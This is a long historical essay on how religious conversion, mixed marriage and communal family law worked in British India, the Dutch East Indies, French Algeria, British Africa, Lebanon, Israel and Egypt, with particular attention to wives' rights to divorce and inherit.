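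Husbands' lawyers tried to prove that the conversions were fake. In the Punjab, Resham Bibi told a district judge that she no longer believed in God, the Koran or the Prophet. He told her to eat pork in his courtroom, and when she refused, he ruled that she was lying and still married. In 1937 the Lahore High Court overruled him. Justice Din Mohammad held that courts could ask whether someone had renounced a religion but not why, and that probing her disbelief was "sheer intermeddling". Other judges dissolved marriages while openly accepting that the wife had been baptised only to get rid of her husband.

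De counts nine published Lahore decisions of this kind between 1924 and 1937. The religious scholar Ashraf Ali Thanavi believed there were thousands of such women. The true number must have been well above nine, because few family disputes reached a high court and even fewer appeared in the law reports, but nothing supports Thanavi's figure. The problem hardly arose in southern India. A Madras judge explained that local Muslim judges there readily arranged divorces for wives, so the wives had no need to leave Islam.

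Thanavi had ruled in 1913 that apostasy ended a marriage. In 1931, alarmed by Christian missions in the Punjab, he ruled that it did not, and proposed using rules from the Maliki school of Islamic law to give wives more grounds for divorce. A Muslim legislator, Muhammad Ahmed Kazmi, introduced a bill on both points in 1936. Kazmi was an unexpected advocate for women, since he had earlier tried to exempt Muslims from the law against child marriage.

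The Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act of 1939 gave a Muslim wife the right to a divorce if, among other grounds, her husband had been missing for four years, had failed to maintain her for two years, or had treated her cruelly. Leaving Islam no longer dissolved her marriage "by itself", but she could still sue for divorce on these grounds afterwards.

The bill's strongest opponents in the assembly were orthodox Hindus, who feared that a Hindu woman whom Muslims had abducted and converted would stay married to a Muslim after returning to Hinduism. Kazmi's supporters won them over with an exception. A woman who had converted to Islam and then returned to her former faith could still leave her husband under the old rule, but a woman born a Muslim could not. A Delhi court was still applying the old rule in 2014, according to The Hindu. De reads the bargain as one between community leaders who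 each wanted to keep their own women. This reading fits the exception very well, but it gives too little weight to the divorce grounds, which were wider than those available to Hindu or Christian wives.

### Vera Tiscenko's case

The Hedaya, like the Ottoman kadis, also let a wife who converted to Islam leave her husband if he refused an invitation to convert. Hindu wives could not divorce, so this was almost their only way out of a marriage. The Calcutta High Court accepted the rule, and in 1929 it freed a woman from her marriage even though she said frankly that she had converted because she was unhappy.

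Vera Tiscenko, a Polish actress, became a Muslim in Calcutta in 1940 and cabled her husband in Edinburgh, asking him to convert too. He refused, but agreed not to contest the case. Justice Edgley nevertheless appointed three barristers to argue the husband's side, and dismissed her suit, partly because the marriage and the husband were both foreign. He added that the Islamic rule was obsolete in any case, because a convert should not be able to impose a newly acquired law on someone who had kept the old one. He thought the 1939 act showed that legislators agreed.

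The appeal judges upheld Edgley's decision only because the case had a foreign element, and one warned against applying his other remarks to people settled in India. Judges in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras applied them anyway, refusing to dissolve the marriages of Hindu, Jewish and Parsi wives. De finds one reported exception, the case of a Hindu girl of eighteen whose husband had beaten her senseless.

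Edgley's principle is attractive, and it answers the objection that conversion lets one spouse rewrite the terms of a marriage, but its effect was harsher than that of the 1939 act. The act stopped Muslim wives from ending a marriage simply by leaving Islam, but it also gave them grounds for divorce. The judges stopped Hindu wives from using conversion to end a marriage when they had no other way out, and Hindu women in most of India had no general right to divorce until 1955. Tiscenko married her Muslim fiancé in 1940 anyway.

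### The divided marriage at three dates

When a wife left her community and her husband stayed, the legal consequences depended on which community she left and which she joined. "Inheritance" here means what she could claim from her relatives.

| The wife's move | Before 1850 | After 1866 | After 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu to Christian | Marriage stands; she loses her inheritance | A court can end the marriage if her husband rejects her for converting; she keeps her inheritance | Same as after 1866 |
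| Muslim to Christian | Marriage ends; she cannot inherit from Muslims | Marriage ends; she keeps her inheritance | Marriage stands unless she proves a ground for divorce; she keeps her inheritance |
| Hindu to Muslim | Islamic law ends the marriage if her husband refuses to convert, Hindu law does not; she loses her inheritance | Calcutta judges follow the Islamic rule if she has given him notice; she keeps her inheritance | From 1941 most judges hold that the marriage stands; she keeps her inheritance |

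The entries for the years before 1850 describe doctrine, because few such cases from that time are on record. The later entries for inheritance are more certain, because the act of 1850 applied to every religion.

None of these acts settled custody, so a wife who won her freedom and inheritance might still lose her children. Courts generally favoured the father and his religion. In 1871 the Privy Council upheld the removal of a girl from her mother, Helen Skinner, who had become a Muslim after the girl's Christian father died.

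### Were the British neutral?

Queen Victoria promised in 1858 that none of her Indian subjects would be "in any ways favored" or molested because of their religion. Compared with the Ottomans, the British can fairly claim to have kept that promise. They did not punish people for leaving any religion, and their courts accepted a Hindu's testimony against a Muslim. The act of 1850 protected a Christian who became a Hindu as much as a Hindu who became a Christian, and judges in the Lahore cases let Muslim women leave Islam without examining their sincerity.

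The act of 1866 favoured the rulers' religion. A Hindu who became a Christian could get a court to end the marriage, but neither Parliament nor the Indian legislature offered anything similar to a Christian who became a Hindu, or to a Hindu who became a Muslim. Still, the government was not simply promoting conversion. De cites Gauri Viswanathan's view that officials feared mass conversions would lead to violence, and that they were cool towards women who became Christians.

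The British also interfered in personal law while saying they were not. Rukhmabai, a Hindu woman whose family had married her off at eleven, refused to live with her husband. He sued for restitution of conjugal rights, an English church remedy that judges were willing to use to send a Hindu wife back to her husband, although they would not grant her an English divorce. Rukhmabai lost, and escaped prison only because her husband accepted money instead.

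Men and women fared differently under nearly all these laws. The colonial legislature and courts did not act to stop Hindu men from converting to Islam to take another wife, but they did act to stop women from converting to leave a husband. Many legislators and judges were Indian by then, so British prejudice cannot be the whole explanation. Elected politicians cared about the size of their religious communities, and when a wife converted, her community also lost any children she would later have.

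Where the personal laws gave no acceptable answer, judges relied on "justice, equity and good conscience" or on public policy, as if these stood above all the communities. One of the Muslim judges in the Tiscenko appeal disagreed, arguing that a country without a single personal law could not have a single public policy or a single good conscience.

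## Mixed disputes under Dutch, French and British colonial rule, 1830 to 1960

Courts in Calcutta decided suits between Hindus and Muslims by the defendant's law, and in Istanbul a Christian who had a dispute with a Muslim had to go to the kadi. Other colonial governments took different approaches. The Dutch in what is now Indonesia developed detailed rules for choosing between laws. The French in Algeria let Muslims keep their own family law but denied citizenship to those who did. In much of Africa, the British left most disputes to chiefs but kept the power to reject customs they found offensive.

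### The population groups of the Dutch East Indies

From 1848 the law of the Dutch East Indies divided people into Europeans and "natives". Chinese and Arabs counted as natives until 1920, when they became a third group, the Foreign Orientals. Europeans lived under a civil code modelled on the Dutch one, and Indonesians lived under adat, a mostly unwritten customary law that varied from island to island. Dutch jurists called this a system of equivalence between laws. De Hart (2019), in *Some Cursory Remarks on Race, Mixture and Law by Three Dutch Jurists*, calls it apartheid, because natives also faced harsher criminal punishments and only Europeans could travel freely through the colony.

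An Indonesian who became a Christian remained a native in law, so conversion mattered much less than it did under the Ottomans, but there were other ways to change groups. According to Jessurun d'Oliveira's *De Gouden Koets en zijn Koloniale Kant*, the child of an Indonesian mother and a European father became European if the parents married or the father recognised the child. The governor-general could also declare somebody European and print the name in the official gazette, the Staatsblad, though "Staatsblad European" became an insult.

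With several laws in force, judges needed rules for cases between members of different groups. Dutch lawyers called these rules *intergentiel recht*. They determined which group's law applied and which court could hear the case, and sometimes they resolved the dispute directly. R.D. Kollewijn, who became a professor in Batavia (now Jakarta) in 1924, was one of the first to study them systematically. He translated the term as "interracial law", but Schiller (1942), in *Conflict of Laws in Indonesia*, thought the name unfortunate because the groups did not correspond to races.

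Indonesians could also submit to European private law voluntarily. Under a law of 1917 they could do so completely, in part, or for a single transaction. The same law presumed submission when an Indonesian used a legal form that existed only in European law.

### A farmer's debt

Suppose a Javanese farmer borrows 300 guilders from a Dutch merchant, cannot repay it, and owns nothing of value except a rice field. Because the farmer is the defendant, the merchant has to sue in the native court, where a Dutch judge usually presides.

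The law that governs the debt depends on how the two men made their agreement. If it was an ordinary spoken loan, the judge has to infer from the circumstances which law they had in mind. If the farmer signed a promissory note, which adat did not have, he is presumed to have submitted to European law for that transaction, even if he had never heard of the commercial code.

The field is a separate question, because the law governing land did not depend on who claimed it. From 1875, colonial law also forbade Indonesians to transfer land held under native law to anyone outside their group. The merchant can therefore win his suit without becoming the owner of the field. The ban protected farmers from losing their land to Europeans and Chinese, but it also made the land worth less as security for a loan.

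Chinese traders had less say over which law governed their dealings. The government extended much of European private law to them, including almost the whole civil code by 1917. Jessurun d'Oliveira observes that the change often suited their European trading partners better than it suited them. The task of learning the other party's law passed from European creditors to Chinese debtors.

### A wife takes her husband's law

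Before 1848, Christians and non-Christians in the Dutch East Indies could not marry each other. From 1848 they could, provided the non-European partner first submitted to European private law. The authorities hoped this condition would discourage Indonesian men from marrying European women.

The rule of 1848 left some people under two laws. In 1896 Halima, an Indonesian woman, married a Dutch citizen of mixed European and Chinese descent. In 1912 she was accused of stealing gas. The local native court declined to try her because it assumed she had her husband's status. In 1913 the colony's High Court disagreed, because marriage had given Halima her husband's nationality but not his race, and criminal law depended on race. De Hart thinks she probably faced hard labour, a punishment that did not apply to Europeans.

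An 1898 regulation on mixed marriages replaced the old rule with a simpler one, under which a wife took her husband's legal status in both private and public law.

| Couple | Under the rule of 1848 | Under the regulation of 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| European husband, Indonesian wife | She comes under European private law but native criminal law | She becomes European |
| Indonesian husband, European wife | He comes under European private law but native public law; she stays European | She becomes a native |

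Under the new rule, a wife takes her husband's status whichever group he belongs to. This looks neutral between the communities, but L.W.C. van den Berg, the jurist who proposed the rule in 1887, wanted as few "truly European" women as possible to marry Indonesians and expected the loss of status to put them off. He also thought that a European wife would not respect a husband who still owed the government forced labour, and his solution was to lower her status to match his.

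The colony's association of lawyers backed van den Berg by nine votes to two. M.C. Piepers, who chaired the meeting, was appalled that a European woman might be punished under native criminal law. He summed up the majority's view as "a woman who degrades herself by such a marriage deserves it". J.H. Abendanon, one of the two opponents, wanted both spouses to come under European law. The colony's director of justice suggested that the "lower" partner should come under the law of the "higher" one, regardless of sex. That would have protected European wives, but it would also have written the ranking of the groups into the rule.

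The argument was about very few marriages. Between 1886 and 1897, about 40 European women married Indonesian men, while more than 1,000 European men married Indonesian women. The consequences for those 40 women could be serious, because native law might let a husband take a second wife or repudiate the first. Lawyers justified the wife's change to native status as her own choice because she had agreed to the marriage, but she could not marry without accepting that status. Even a Dutch woman who married an Indonesian student in the Netherlands and never left the country became a native in colonial law.

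A 1901 amendment provided that a difference of religion could never prevent a mixed marriage, which contradicted the Islamic ban on Muslim women marrying non-Muslims. The commission behind it argued that Muslim women in the Indies lived under adat, which did not contain the ban. That may have been true in some places, but the commission did not trust local officials to make such distinctions, so it overrode the ban everywhere. The amendment widened European men's choice of wives, as De Hart points out, and the government respected communal law less when that law restricted them.

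Indonesia kept the regulation after Dutch rule ended and did not replace it until 1974. The regulation also affected who remained Dutch after independence. Children of a Dutch father generally kept their citizenship, while children of a Dutch mother and an Indonesian father lost theirs.

### Citizenship at the price of personal law

When the French took Algiers in 1830, they promised not to interfere with the inhabitants' religion. Muslims and Jews became French subjects after the annexation of 1834, but not citizens. In 1865 Emperor Napoleon III issued a decree setting out how they could become citizens. According to the French text reproduced by the history teachers' association APHG, a Muslim native was French but remained under Muslim law. He could ask for the rights of a citizen, and if he received them, French civil law governed him.

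A Muslim in French Algeria could become a citizen without giving up Islam, but he had to give up five practices, which Weil (2003) lists in *Le statut des musulmans en Algérie coloniale*: having several wives, divorcing a wife at will, marrying off a child without the child's consent, favouring sons in inheritance, and claiming as legitimate a child born up to five years after a marriage had ended, under a doctrine that a child could "sleep" in the womb. Most of these were powers that men held over women and children, so a husband would have given up more than a wife by becoming a citizen. But a Muslim woman who became a citizen also gained fewer rights, because French women could not vote until 1944.

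Between 1865 and 1915 only 2,396 Algerian Muslims became citizens, out of a population of about three million in 1865. Most were soldiers, officials or converts to Catholicism. A 1919 law created a second procedure but imposed new conditions, and only 1,204 people had used it successfully by 1930. At independence in 1962, about ten thousand Muslims were full citizens through their own naturalisation or a parent's.

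Many Muslims surely did not want to give up their personal law, and some considered doing so a betrayal of Islam. This reluctance is the usual explanation for these figures, but Weil shows that officials also did much to stop those who were willing. An applicant needed eight documents and had to undergo an inquiry into his morals and family life. In September 1871 groups of Kabyles, a Berber people of northern Algeria, arrived in the town of Bougie to apply. The army jailed the most influential of them and sent horsemen to order others to stay at home. Eighty-two managed to register anyway. In another Kabyle district, 72 applications lay untouched for two to four years.

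Recorded refusals were rare before 1899, perhaps because few people applied, but the events at Bougie suggest that officials could also stop people before they applied. The figures therefore give only a minimum for the number of Muslims who would have accepted French law, and they do not show how much of the shortfall was due to loyalty to Islamic law and how much to obstruction.

In France's towns in India, by contrast, men could vote while keeping their personal law, and from 1881 anyone over 21 could come under French law by making a declaration, without an official's approval. The inhabitants of four towns in Senegal also had political rights without giving up their own law. French law would therefore have allowed Muslims in Algeria to vote while keeping their personal law. But they greatly outnumbered the settlers, who could have lost control if Muslims had been able to vote.

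Algerians could not change their legal status by converting either. In 1903 the appeal court in Algiers held that "Muslim" was not a purely religious term and covered everyone of Muslim origin who had not been admitted to citizenship. An Algerian who became a Catholic thus remained a Muslim in law. He still came under the kadi where there was one, and under the *indigénat*, a list of offences that applied only to natives. These included holding a meeting without permission, leaving the district without a travel permit, and making an offensive remark to an official who was off duty. A convert's own choice had no effect in Algeria until the state approved it, whereas a judge in British India had looked at how a convert lived to decide which law he had chosen.

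### The Jews of Algeria become French

The decree of 1865 offered Algerian Jews the same terms, and very few accepted them individually. Yet about 10,000 of a community of some 30,000 signed a petition asking Napoleon III to naturalise them collectively. Algeria's provincial councils supported collective naturalisation every year from 1865 to 1869.

On 24 October 1870 France's new republican government, at war with Prussia, declared the native Jews of Algeria's departments to be French citizens. The measure is known as the Crémieux Decree, after the minister of justice, Adolphe Crémieux. The English text of *The Crémieux Decree* makes French law govern their personal status from that date but protects rights they had already acquired. An earlier draft would have let any Jew decline citizenship within a year. Weil attributes the removal of this option to the governor-general, Patrice de Mac-Mahon,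 not to Crémieux.

The decree gave Jews political rights and spared them the obstruction that Muslims faced. It also took Jewish personal law away from those who wanted to keep it. This mattered a good deal for marriage, because France had abolished divorce in 1816 and did not restore it until 1884. For fourteen years, a rabbi could dissolve an Algerian Jewish marriage in the eyes of the community, but the state still treated the couple as married. This left a Jewish wife who wanted to remarry worse off than she had been before the decree.

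Historians still argue about how far Algerian Jews chose their new status, and Ofrath's *The Crémieux Decree 150 Years On* re-examines the decree in terms of choice. The petition is good evidence that many wanted citizenship, but it is not evidence that all did, or that the signatories would have opposed a right to decline.

The new citizens' position also remained uncertain. In July 1871 the government proposed repealing the decree, and Crémieux had to accept a compromise that restricted the decree to Jews with roots in the territory already under French rule. *En marge du décret Crémieux* (Blévis, 2012) studies Jews whom the decree left out, including those of the M'zab, a desert region that France annexed in 1882. These excluded Jews kept native status unless they obtained citizenship individually. During the Second World War the Vichy government, which collaborated with Nazi Germany,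 revoked the citizenship granted in 1870. *Complex Compatriots* finds that Algerian Jews nevertheless remained committed to being French through the war of independence.

### Native courts and the repugnancy test in British Africa

In most of its African colonies, Britain left everyday disputes to native courts, where chiefs or elders judged other Africans. A district officer supervised these courts and could often change their decisions. From 1929, appeals in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, went through administrators to the governor instead of to the colony's judges. The system was cheap and gave chiefs a reason to cooperate.

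Native courts usually applied the custom of the area in which they sat. An African who moved to another people's district could therefore have a case decided under the local chief's law. Native courts generally had no power over Europeans, so disputes between Africans and Europeans went to British courts, which normally applied English law. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, an ordinance of 1876 allowed judges to apply African custom in such cases if English law would cause substantial injustice.

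The colonial government also limited custom itself through the repugnancy test. A court first had to establish what the custom was, then decide whether it was repugnant to "natural justice". If it was, the custom had no legal force. In a Nigerian case of 1931, the Privy Council held that a court could reject a barbarous custom but could not turn it into a milder one. But a community could change its own custom, and judges could then enforce the new version.

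The test rested on the judges' own idea of justice. In 1938 a creditor in Tanganyika tried to take a father's cattle as payment for a wrong his son had committed. Witnesses said that the custom of the Turu people made the father liable. Judge Wilson refused, explaining that a British court in Africa could apply only a British standard of justice and morality. Many Turu might well have agreed that a father should not pay for his adult son, but under Wilson's reasoning their opinion was irrelevant.

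Sometimes the test protected people whom custom treated badly. In a 1932 Nigerian case, a man had paid bridewealth, the marriage payment to a bride's family, for a girl when she was still a child. She later married someone else and had two children. The first man claimed the children because nobody had returned his payment. The court rejected the custom, and the children stayed with their parents. A woman in the same position had no such protection if her case never left the native court, and native courts heard far more cases than British judges did.

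### Who made customary law?

Martin Chanock's *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985) argues that the customary law of colonial Malawi and Zambia was largely a product of colonial rule. Men were leaving their villages to work in mines, and women were moving to the towns, where some lived with men their families had not approved. Older men feared losing control over wives, daughters and sons. They told British officials that custom had once punished adultery severely and had given families firm control over marriage. The officials, who also feared disorder, let the chiefs' courts enforce these claims, and arrangements that families had previously negotiated became fixed rules.

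Chanock's account resembles Francis Snyder's work on Senegal, but it puts more weight on anxiety about women. Its strength is that it explains why elders and officials cooperated. Elders gained the state's backing for their version of custom, and officials got a law that seemed authentically African and kept people in their place.

In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), Mahmood Mamdani focuses more on the power of the people who enforced the customs than on whether the customs were authentic. He argues that colonial states governed Europeans mainly as citizens with rights, and rural Africans as subjects of a tribal authority. The chief could make rules, judge people who broke them, collect taxes and order forced labour. Mamdani calls this "decentralized despotism". If he is right, even a perfectly accurate record of old custom would not have protected villagers, because they could not complain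 about the chief to any independent body.

Other historians think both accounts overstate colonial control. In *No Condition Is Permanent* (1993), Sara Berry describes officials looking for settled custom and finding rival versions of it, so that disputes over land and authority stayed open. Brett Shadle (1999) finds that British officials and African judges in Kenya resisted writing down customary law for most of the period from 1930 to 1960, and that the courts kept adapting it. Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that rulers could not simply invent traditions, because people would ignore a chief whose claims made no sense to them. Richard Roberts found that women in the French Soudan, now Mali, were seeking divorces in the new colonial courts soon after the courts opened.

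These studies seriously weaken the claim that customary law was rigid, but they do less to weaken the claim that it favoured senior men. A flexible rule leaves more to the judge, and most judges were senior men. A wife who could argue about custom had a better chance than one who faced a written code, but she still had to persuade people with an interest in the outcome. Mamdani's account probably fits rural districts under strong chiefs best. It fits less well in the towns, where native courts also judged Africans who lived far from their chiefs.

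### How rank decided technical questions

In the colonies, which law governed a contract or a marriage often depended on the relative power of the groups involved. In 1899 the Dutch reclassified Japanese residents of the Indies as Europeans. The official reason was that Japan had adopted laws based on European models, but Jessurun d'Oliveira attributes the change to Japan's growing power. The Chinese, who were far more numerous and had lived there for much longer, remained classed with the natives. The Ottoman sultan's Muslim subjects counted as Europeans if they came from the European part of the empire and as Orientals if they came from the rest, so some asked the Ottoman consul in Batavia to arrange a European origin for them.

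Under English evidence law, a wife did not have to testify against her husband. In 1917 a court in British East Africa, in what is now Kenya, refused this protection to a woman married under African custom because the chief justice thought such a union was closer to buying a wife than to marriage. The ruling deprived the husband of a safeguard at his trial and denied his wife legal recognition of their marriage.

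The Dutch and French governments both held that land should have its own law, regardless of the owner's community, but only France wanted the land for large numbers of settlers. In 1873 France put the ownership and sale of land in Algeria under French law, whoever owned it. Families who had held land jointly could now be forced to divide it, and settlers could buy it more easily. In the Indies, a Dutch ban of 1875 stopped Europeans from acquiring Indonesian fields.

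Algeria's settlers also needed to keep their political majority. By the 1880s foreigners, mostly Spaniards and Italians, were close to outnumbering the French. An 1889 law made these foreigners' Algerian-born children French without their having to apply, either automatically or when they came of age. The law excluded Muslims at the request of Algeria's deputies. Muslims still had to apply for citizenship and convince an official of their good morals, even if their families had lived in Algeria for centuries.

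In 1936 the French government proposed letting about 24,000 Algerian Muslims keep their personal law and vote alongside 200,000 French electors. Settler politicians blocked it. Ten years later France recognised all its nationals as citizens, whatever their personal law. But most Algerian Muslims voted in a separate electoral college, which had the same number of seats in parliament as the college for everyone else. In 1954 Algeria had about 8.5 million Muslims and fewer than a million other French citizens.

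## Communal family law in Lebanon, Israel and Egypt, 1920 to 2026

After the First World War, France and Britain took over the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces under League of Nations mandates, with France governing Lebanon and Britain governing Palestine. Egypt, which Britain had occupied since 1882, became formally independent in 1922. Lebanon, Israel and Egypt inherited separate family laws for different religious communities and still have them. Sezgin (2014), in *Human Rights under State-Enforced Religious Family Laws in Israel, Egypt and India*, estimates that about a third of the world's people live under such laws.

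### How recognition became a list

The Ottoman government had recognised communities one at a time, usually after petitions or foreign pressure, whereas the mandate governments drew up lists of recognised communities. In Palestine, a British order of 1922 gave religious communities' courts authority over their members' family matters, and by 1939 it named nine Christian communities and the Jewish one. Muslims did not need to be on the list because they already had state courts. Israel kept the list after 1948 and added the Druze, the Anglicans and the Baha'is, for a total of fourteen recognised communities including the Muslims.

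In Lebanon, the French high commissioner issued Decree No. 60 in 1936. It listed the religious communities, required each to submit its family law for approval, and let any adult move from one to another. Citizens who belonged to no community were to live under civil law, but parliament has never passed a civil family law. Sunni Muslims objected to being treated as one community among many and to letting Muslims leave Islam, so in 1939 France exempted Muslims from the decree. Lebanon now recognises 18 communities: 12 Christian, four Muslim, one Druze and one Jewish.

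A 1955 law had a similar effect in Egypt, which made no such list. It let non-Muslims keep their own family law only if their community already had organised courts, so a community that formed later could not qualify.

| | Who judges | What communal law covers | How the state can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Each community's own courts | Marriage, divorce, maintenance and custody; also inheritance for Muslims and Druze | The Court of Cassation settles conflicts between courts and can act on serious breaches of public order |
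| Israel | Religious courts; the state appoints and pays the Jewish, Muslim and Druze judges | Marriage and divorce; most other family matters can also go to civil courts | The Supreme Court can overturn rulings that exceed a religious court's powers |
| Egypt | State judges, since 1956 | Mainly marriage and divorce, if both spouses belong to the same denomination | Ordinary appeals; judges can also refuse a rule that offends public order |

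### Divorce in Lebanon

Lebanon's communities have 15 separate family laws. Human Rights Watch's *Unequal and Unprotected* (2015) reviewed all of them, along with 447 recent judgments from the religious courts, and drew on interviews with more than 70 people. It found that women fared worse than men in every community.

A Sunni or Shia husband can divorce his wife whenever he likes, without going to court. A wife can have the same power only if the marriage contract gives it to her, which few contracts do. Of 150 divorce judgments from Sunni and Shia courts, only three were based on such a clause, and none of the 14 Muslim women interviewed had one.

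A Sunni wife without the clause has to sue and show that her husband is at fault, for instance because he has stopped supporting her. Human Rights Watch reviewed 65 cases that wives had won and found that judges often blamed the wife for part of the marriage's failure, even when her husband had beaten her, and reduced what he owed her. Many women therefore gave up this money in advance in exchange for their husband's agreement to a divorce. A Shia wife cannot sue for this kind of divorce. She can ask a senior cleric to divorce her on her husband's behalf, which may take two years.

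Catholics cannot divorce and can only seek an annulment. Orthodox and Evangelical courts can dissolve a marriage if one spouse has tried to kill the other, but lesser violence justifies only a separation. If the couple do not reconcile, an Orthodox court may dissolve the marriage after three years and an Evangelical court after two.

These findings are good evidence of how judges reason, but weaker evidence of how often that reasoning harms wives. The interviewed wives had all been through a divorce or custody dispute, so they do not represent wives in general. On the other hand, the 65 Sunni cases leave out women who sued and lost, and women who never sued.

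The Lebanese state does little to correct the religious courts. Parliament passed a law against domestic violence in April 2014, but the law lets personal status laws prevail wherever the two conflict. A civil judge can issue an order protecting a woman from her husband, but the religious judge who hears her divorce does not have to consider it.

### A Lebanese wife changes religion

Under the 1936 decree, the religious law under which a couple marries governs their marriage unless both spouses leave that community. If a wife leaves the Maronite Church, which is Catholic, for the Orthodox Church because it allows divorce, her husband can still hold her to Catholic law by remaining a Maronite. Couples who agree to part can convert together.

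A Christian husband can also become a Muslim and marry again without divorcing his first wife. Human Rights Watch found no comparable way for a Christian wife to leave a consummated marriage.

By contrast, a Muslim wife who becomes a Christian loses her marriage and her inheritance from Muslim relatives, as under the Ottomans, but the state does not punish her for converting. Lebanon's 1959 inheritance law for non-Muslims excludes any heir whose own law would exclude Christians, so a Christian who becomes a Muslim also loses her share.

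Custody depends on which court handles the marriage. Every community makes the father the children's guardian, and most let the mother keep them only while they are young. She can lose them earlier if she remarries or neglects their religious education, and a husband could easily accuse a wife who has left his religion of such neglect.

### Marrying in Cyprus and leaving the register

Many Lebanese couples avoid the religious courts by marrying abroad, often in Cyprus. Lebanon recognises these civil marriages, and if the couple later divorce, a Lebanese civil judge applies the law of the country where they married. Marrying abroad helps two Muslims much less, because the Islamic courts keep their authority over them wherever they marry. It also does not help a wife who has already married in church.

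In 2009 Lebanon's interior minister, Ziad Baroud, allowed citizens to remove their sect from the civil register. Kholoud Sukkarieh and Nidal Darwish, a Sunni and a Shia, did so and then married before a notary in Lebanon. They relied on the 1936 decree, which promised that people outside the communities would live under civil law. The interior ministry registered the marriage in April 2013, and a few other couples followed before a later minister stopped accepting such contracts. Parliament had never written the civil law, so each couple depended on how the minister in office interpreted the decree.

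Attempts to pass a civil marriage law have failed for decades, and in 2026 Lebanon still had none of its own. In 1998 the cabinet approved President Elias Hrawi's bill for optional civil marriage, but the prime minister, Rafik Hariri, would not send it to parliament, and Muslim and Christian clergy opposed it. Human Rights Watch called for an optional civil code in 2015, and legislators have proposed several.

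### Marriage and divorce in Israel

Sezgin argues that Israel's leaders kept communal family law to preserve a single Jewish identity and to keep the country's other inhabitants divided into communities. The leaders also had a more immediate political reason. In 1947 David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, needed the support of Agudat Israel, an Orthodox party, and promised to do everything possible to meet its concerns about marriage. The two explanations are compatible, but the second better explains why secular politicians gave rabbis authority over secular Jews.

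An Israeli law of 1953 put the marriages and divorces of all Jewish citizens and residents under the rabbinical courts, whether or not the couple are religious. These courts apply Jewish religious law, so in Israel a Jew cannot marry a non-Jew, and a man of priestly descent cannot marry a divorced woman.

Civil family courts can decide most related questions, such as property and custody. But a spouse who sues for divorce in a rabbinical court can ask it to decide them too, so for a long time husbands and wives raced to file first in the court they preferred. In *Bavli* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowed the difference between the courts by requiring rabbinical courts to apply the civil rule that spouses share what they acquire during the marriage.

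### Spouses who refuse a divorce

In a rabbinical court, a couple divorces when the husband gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce, of his own free will and she accepts it. The court does not end the marriage itself, so if he refuses, she stays married even when the judges think he should divorce her.

Under Jewish law either spouse can refuse a divorce, but a refusal does more harm to a wife. If she has a child with another man while still married, the child is a *mamzer*, who cannot marry most other Jews. A husband's child by an unmarried woman does not have this status. In rare cases the rabbis also let a husband take another wife, but they never let a wife take another husband.

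Since 1995 rabbinical courts have been able to punish people who disobey an order to divorce. They can stop a husband from leaving the country, suspend his driving licence, block his access to his bank accounts or send him to prison. The judges use these powers cautiously, because a *get* given under improper pressure may be invalid. Wives can also sue husbands for damages in the civil family courts. Some rabbinical judges object that a husband who gives a *get* to avoid paying has not acted freely, so a wife who wins her civil case may find it harder to divorce.

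Estimates of how many wives are refused a *get*, the Jewish bill of divorce, are disputed. Women's organisations give much higher numbers than the rabbinical courts, partly because the courts do not usually count a wife until a judge has ruled that her husband should divorce her. Many women appear in neither count because they have paid for the *get*, often by giving up property or maintenance.

### Israelis without a recognised religion

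Israel's immigration law admits the children, grandchildren and spouses of Jews, but the rabbinical courts count as Jewish only people with a Jewish mother and converts they accept. The population register lists about half a million residents, mostly immigrants from the former Soviet Union and their descendants, as having no religion. No court in Israel can marry them, although they pay taxes and serve in the army.

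Sezgin describes one such immigrant, Sergeant Nikolai Rappaport, whom Hezbollah fighters killed in southern Lebanon in 1998. His mother was not Jewish, so he could not be buried in a Jewish cemetery. The army flew his coffin to Russia.

A 2010 Israeli law lets two people with no religion form a civil union, provided that neither belongs to a recognised community. Before registering a couple, the registrar must notify the religious courts, which can object that one of the partners belongs to their community. The law resembles the Indian act of 1872, which offered civil marriage only to people who renounced the main religions. Few couples have used the Israeli law, probably because most people in Israel are Jews, Muslims, Christians or Druze, and an immigrant without a religion is quite likely to choose a partner from one of these groups.

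Couples whom no Israeli court will marry can marry abroad. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that a registration clerk had to record a Jewish man and a Christian woman as married if they produced a valid certificate from Cyprus. It extended the rule to same-sex couples in 2006. During the pandemic, some couples who could not fly married over a video call with an official in Utah. The interior ministry refused to register these marriages, but in March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered it to, so couples can now marry under American law without leaving Israel.

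Jews who marry abroad are still partly subject to the rabbinical courts. If two Jews marry in Cyprus and later separate, a rabbinical court still has to dissolve the marriage, but since 2006 it has been able to do so without a *get* if the marriage has broken down. This protects a wife whose husband refuses to give a *get*, but she has to secure that protection in advance by marrying abroad.

Jewish law still governs the marriage of a Jewish woman who marries in Israel and later becomes a Christian. It still regards her as a Jew, so she needs a *get* (a Jewish bill of divorce) to end the marriage, and a mandate ordinance of 1927 generally leaves the case with the court that had authority before she converted. The same applies if she gives up religion altogether. Conversion has less effect on her children and her inheritance. Neither parent can change a child's religion without the other's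 consent or a court's approval, and the succession law of 1965 disregards the heir's religion. Israel therefore leaves the marriage itself to the religious community and governs nearly everything that follows from it by law that applies to all communities.

### Egypt without communal courts

In 1955 Gamal Abdel Nasser's government abolished all of Egypt's Muslim, Christian and Jewish religious courts. From January 1956 state judges heard every family case and applied the communities' laws, as British judges had done in India. Sezgin attributes the reform to Nasser's wish to centralise the legal system and, reportedly, also to weaken religious authorities who opposed him.

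The judges applied a Christian law only if both spouses belonged to the same denomination. For disputes between Christian spouses of different denominations, the government used the majority's law, which was Islamic. So if a Coptic Orthodox wife had a Catholic husband, the judge generally applied Islamic law, although neither spouse was a Muslim.

This rule gave people a reason to change churches. The Coptic Orthodox Church's 1938 bylaws allowed nine grounds for divorce, but Pope Shenouda III and his bishops later reduced them to little more than adultery and leaving the faith. An unhappy husband could join another denomination, which brought the marriage under Islamic law, and then divorce his wife at will. Watani, an Egyptian newspaper with close ties to the Coptic community, reports that Islamic law also reduced a Christian daughter's inheritance to half of her brother's.

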